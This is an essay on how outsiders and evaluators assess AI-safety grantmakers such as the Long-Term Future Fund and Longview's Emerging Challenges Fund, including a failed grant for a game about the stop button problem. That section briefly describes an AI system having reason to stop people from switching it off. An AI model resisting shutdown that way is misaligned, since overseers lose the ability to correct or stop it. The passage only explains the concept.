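People outside a funder have less reason to defend its grants, but they usually see less of the evidence. From 2016 to 2021, for example, a donor who writes as Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations, based largely on their published research. Such comparisons help donors who can't read hundreds of papers, but an outsider can't give much credit to research that an organisation keeps private, and MIRI kept most of its research private from 2017 to 2020.

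In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed about two dozen of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. A sample of that size can show whether grantees generally did what they had promised, but it is too small to estimate how often the fund's grants are great successes. If one grant in ten is a great success, a sample of 24 has an 8% chance of containing none and about the same chance of containing five or more. A reviewer could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the fund's grants are great successes, or that a fifth of them are.

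Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that advises donors, had more access to a funder's internal information. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) assessed a public fund for reducing catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Longview Philanthropy showed the reviewers its internal procedures, some private information on all the fund's grants, and part or all of its reasoning for six grants or investigations from its wider work. Some documents had details removed. The reviewers had about ten working days per organisation, including planning and discussion, and no deep expertise in the subject.

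They were not fully independent either. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation.

Townsend found that Longview consulted well-qualified advisers, considered the case against its grants and coordinated with other funders. The reviewers found no important considerations missing from the technical grant they examined most closely, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. They could check results for one older grant, where the grantee had done at least as well as Longview's forecasts implied, although Longview had not fully checked those forecasts.

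One weakness was that forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. The reviewers saw just one proposal that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded, so they learned little about how it turns projects down. They also criticised Longview for having no defined bar. Longview answered that keeping one up to date would take time away from finding grants, and that it made so few grants that it could rank them against each other. The reviewers accepted that this might be right for a funder of its size.

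The same series covered the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* praised the fund's applicants and basic process, but found that its managers recorded too little of their reasoning and replied too slowly. It attributed both problems mainly to a surge in applications. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and split its own fund's money equally between them because it found no good reason to prefer one.

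These judgments are mostly about how the funders worked, and a careful process can still produce useless grants. Reviewers can check more in global health, where the data are better. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can reviewed the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by their effect on wellbeing. When the reviewers put the institute's newer assumptions into its older assessment of the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity came out roughly level with the institute's top choices. They declined to recommend the institute for now, and it promised to make its assumptions consistent. Nobody could recalculate Longview's grants this way, because Longview had no common measure of how much good each one did.

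Giving What We Can planned to reassess both catastrophic-risk funds, but both announced their closure first. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund well took sustained attention, and that Longview was better suited to advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million and will publish a final report. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, only one of eight candidates was ready for evaluation in 2026, and it works on nuclear weapons. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Until then, this series offers donors no current assessment of any fund that specialises in AI safety.

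### The video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a game about the *stop button problem*, which is that an AI system pursuing a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Nicolae searched the web for the game almost two years later and found no trace of it (*Review of Past Grants*, 2024). The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and then abandoned it.

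Nicolae worked from the fund's public database and argued that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. Nicolae also argued that good videos already explained the stop button problem, and that many other grants to video makers, independent researchers and people changing careers seemed to have produced little.

In the comments on *Review of Past Grants*, the person who had led the fund's evaluation agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said they probably wouldn't make it again. They explained that money had been unusually plentiful in 2022 and that most early software ventures produce nothing. They added that donors who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's should not give to the fund, because nobody can provide it for work on the long-term future.

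According to a colleague, grantees report every six months, and the fund can reclaim money spent on anything outside the grant's purpose. It was more reluctant to do so for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what good progress meant. The colleague believed the developer had put in the promised hours. Paying in stages might have been better, but working out the conditions can double the time an application takes.

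The staff also disagreed about whether a finished game would have helped. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One person at the fund knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, and was sceptical of the whole genre. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Since two people at the same fund disagreed about whether a popular, finished game had achieved anything, finishing the stop button game would not have settled whether the grant was a good one. The evaluator suggested asking people in the field what had brought them into it, as an easy way to learn more.

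Nicolae's example shows that the fund could pay for a project that produced nothing and not tell the public. Nicolae picked the example out of hundreds of grants, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

### Why funders rarely publish their failures

Reviews take up grantmakers' time. The game's evaluator said that better public retrospectives would be a top priority if other responsibilities allowed. One commenter proposed spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside reviewer. For a fund that gives $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 every three years, which the commenter thought would pay for four to six months' work. For Coefficient Giving, which gave $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, 2% would be $7 million. Money is therefore not the main obstacle for a large funder, though an outside reviewer would still need hours of the grantmakers' help.

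Publishing a failure can also hurt the grantee, because in a field this small one bad write-up could damage a young researcher's reputation for years. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in its 2017 review for this reason. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees between January 2022 and April 2023, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish reports on their grants. The fund made 327 grants in that period. If people with disappointing projects are more likely to ask for privacy, the published grants will look better than the rest.

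Funders also have reputations to protect, and readers can take a list of faults as a verdict on the whole organisation. A former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund described its shortcomings in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. People who read the draft thought the chair had a negative view of the fund overall, so the chair added that it had probably done a fair amount of good. Giving What We Can found a milder version of the problem in the public reports it wrote for Longview's fund, which left out the case against a grant even though Longview's internal documents nearly always discussed it.

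It can also be unclear when a grant has failed. The evaluator of the video game noted that the developer might still publish something, and a theorist can go a decade without results and still say that some might come. A funder can avoid this by setting a date in advance and judging the grant by what exists then.

A fund can lose what it learned from past grants when the people who made them leave. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, which is why the new team did not inherit its name. Not passing on the name is fair to donors, but some of those people will go on making grants elsewhere, and a public record of their individual forecasts and results would help other funders decide how much to trust them.

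EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. If staff choose which grants the reports cover, successes will probably get more space, which would make the reports less useful. The fund could instead report its failures without exposing anyone by drawing a tenth of its grants at random, having someone else mark the forecasts, and publishing the totals without names. At a few dozen grants a year, the fund would need several years to collect enough results to estimate how often its grants succeed.
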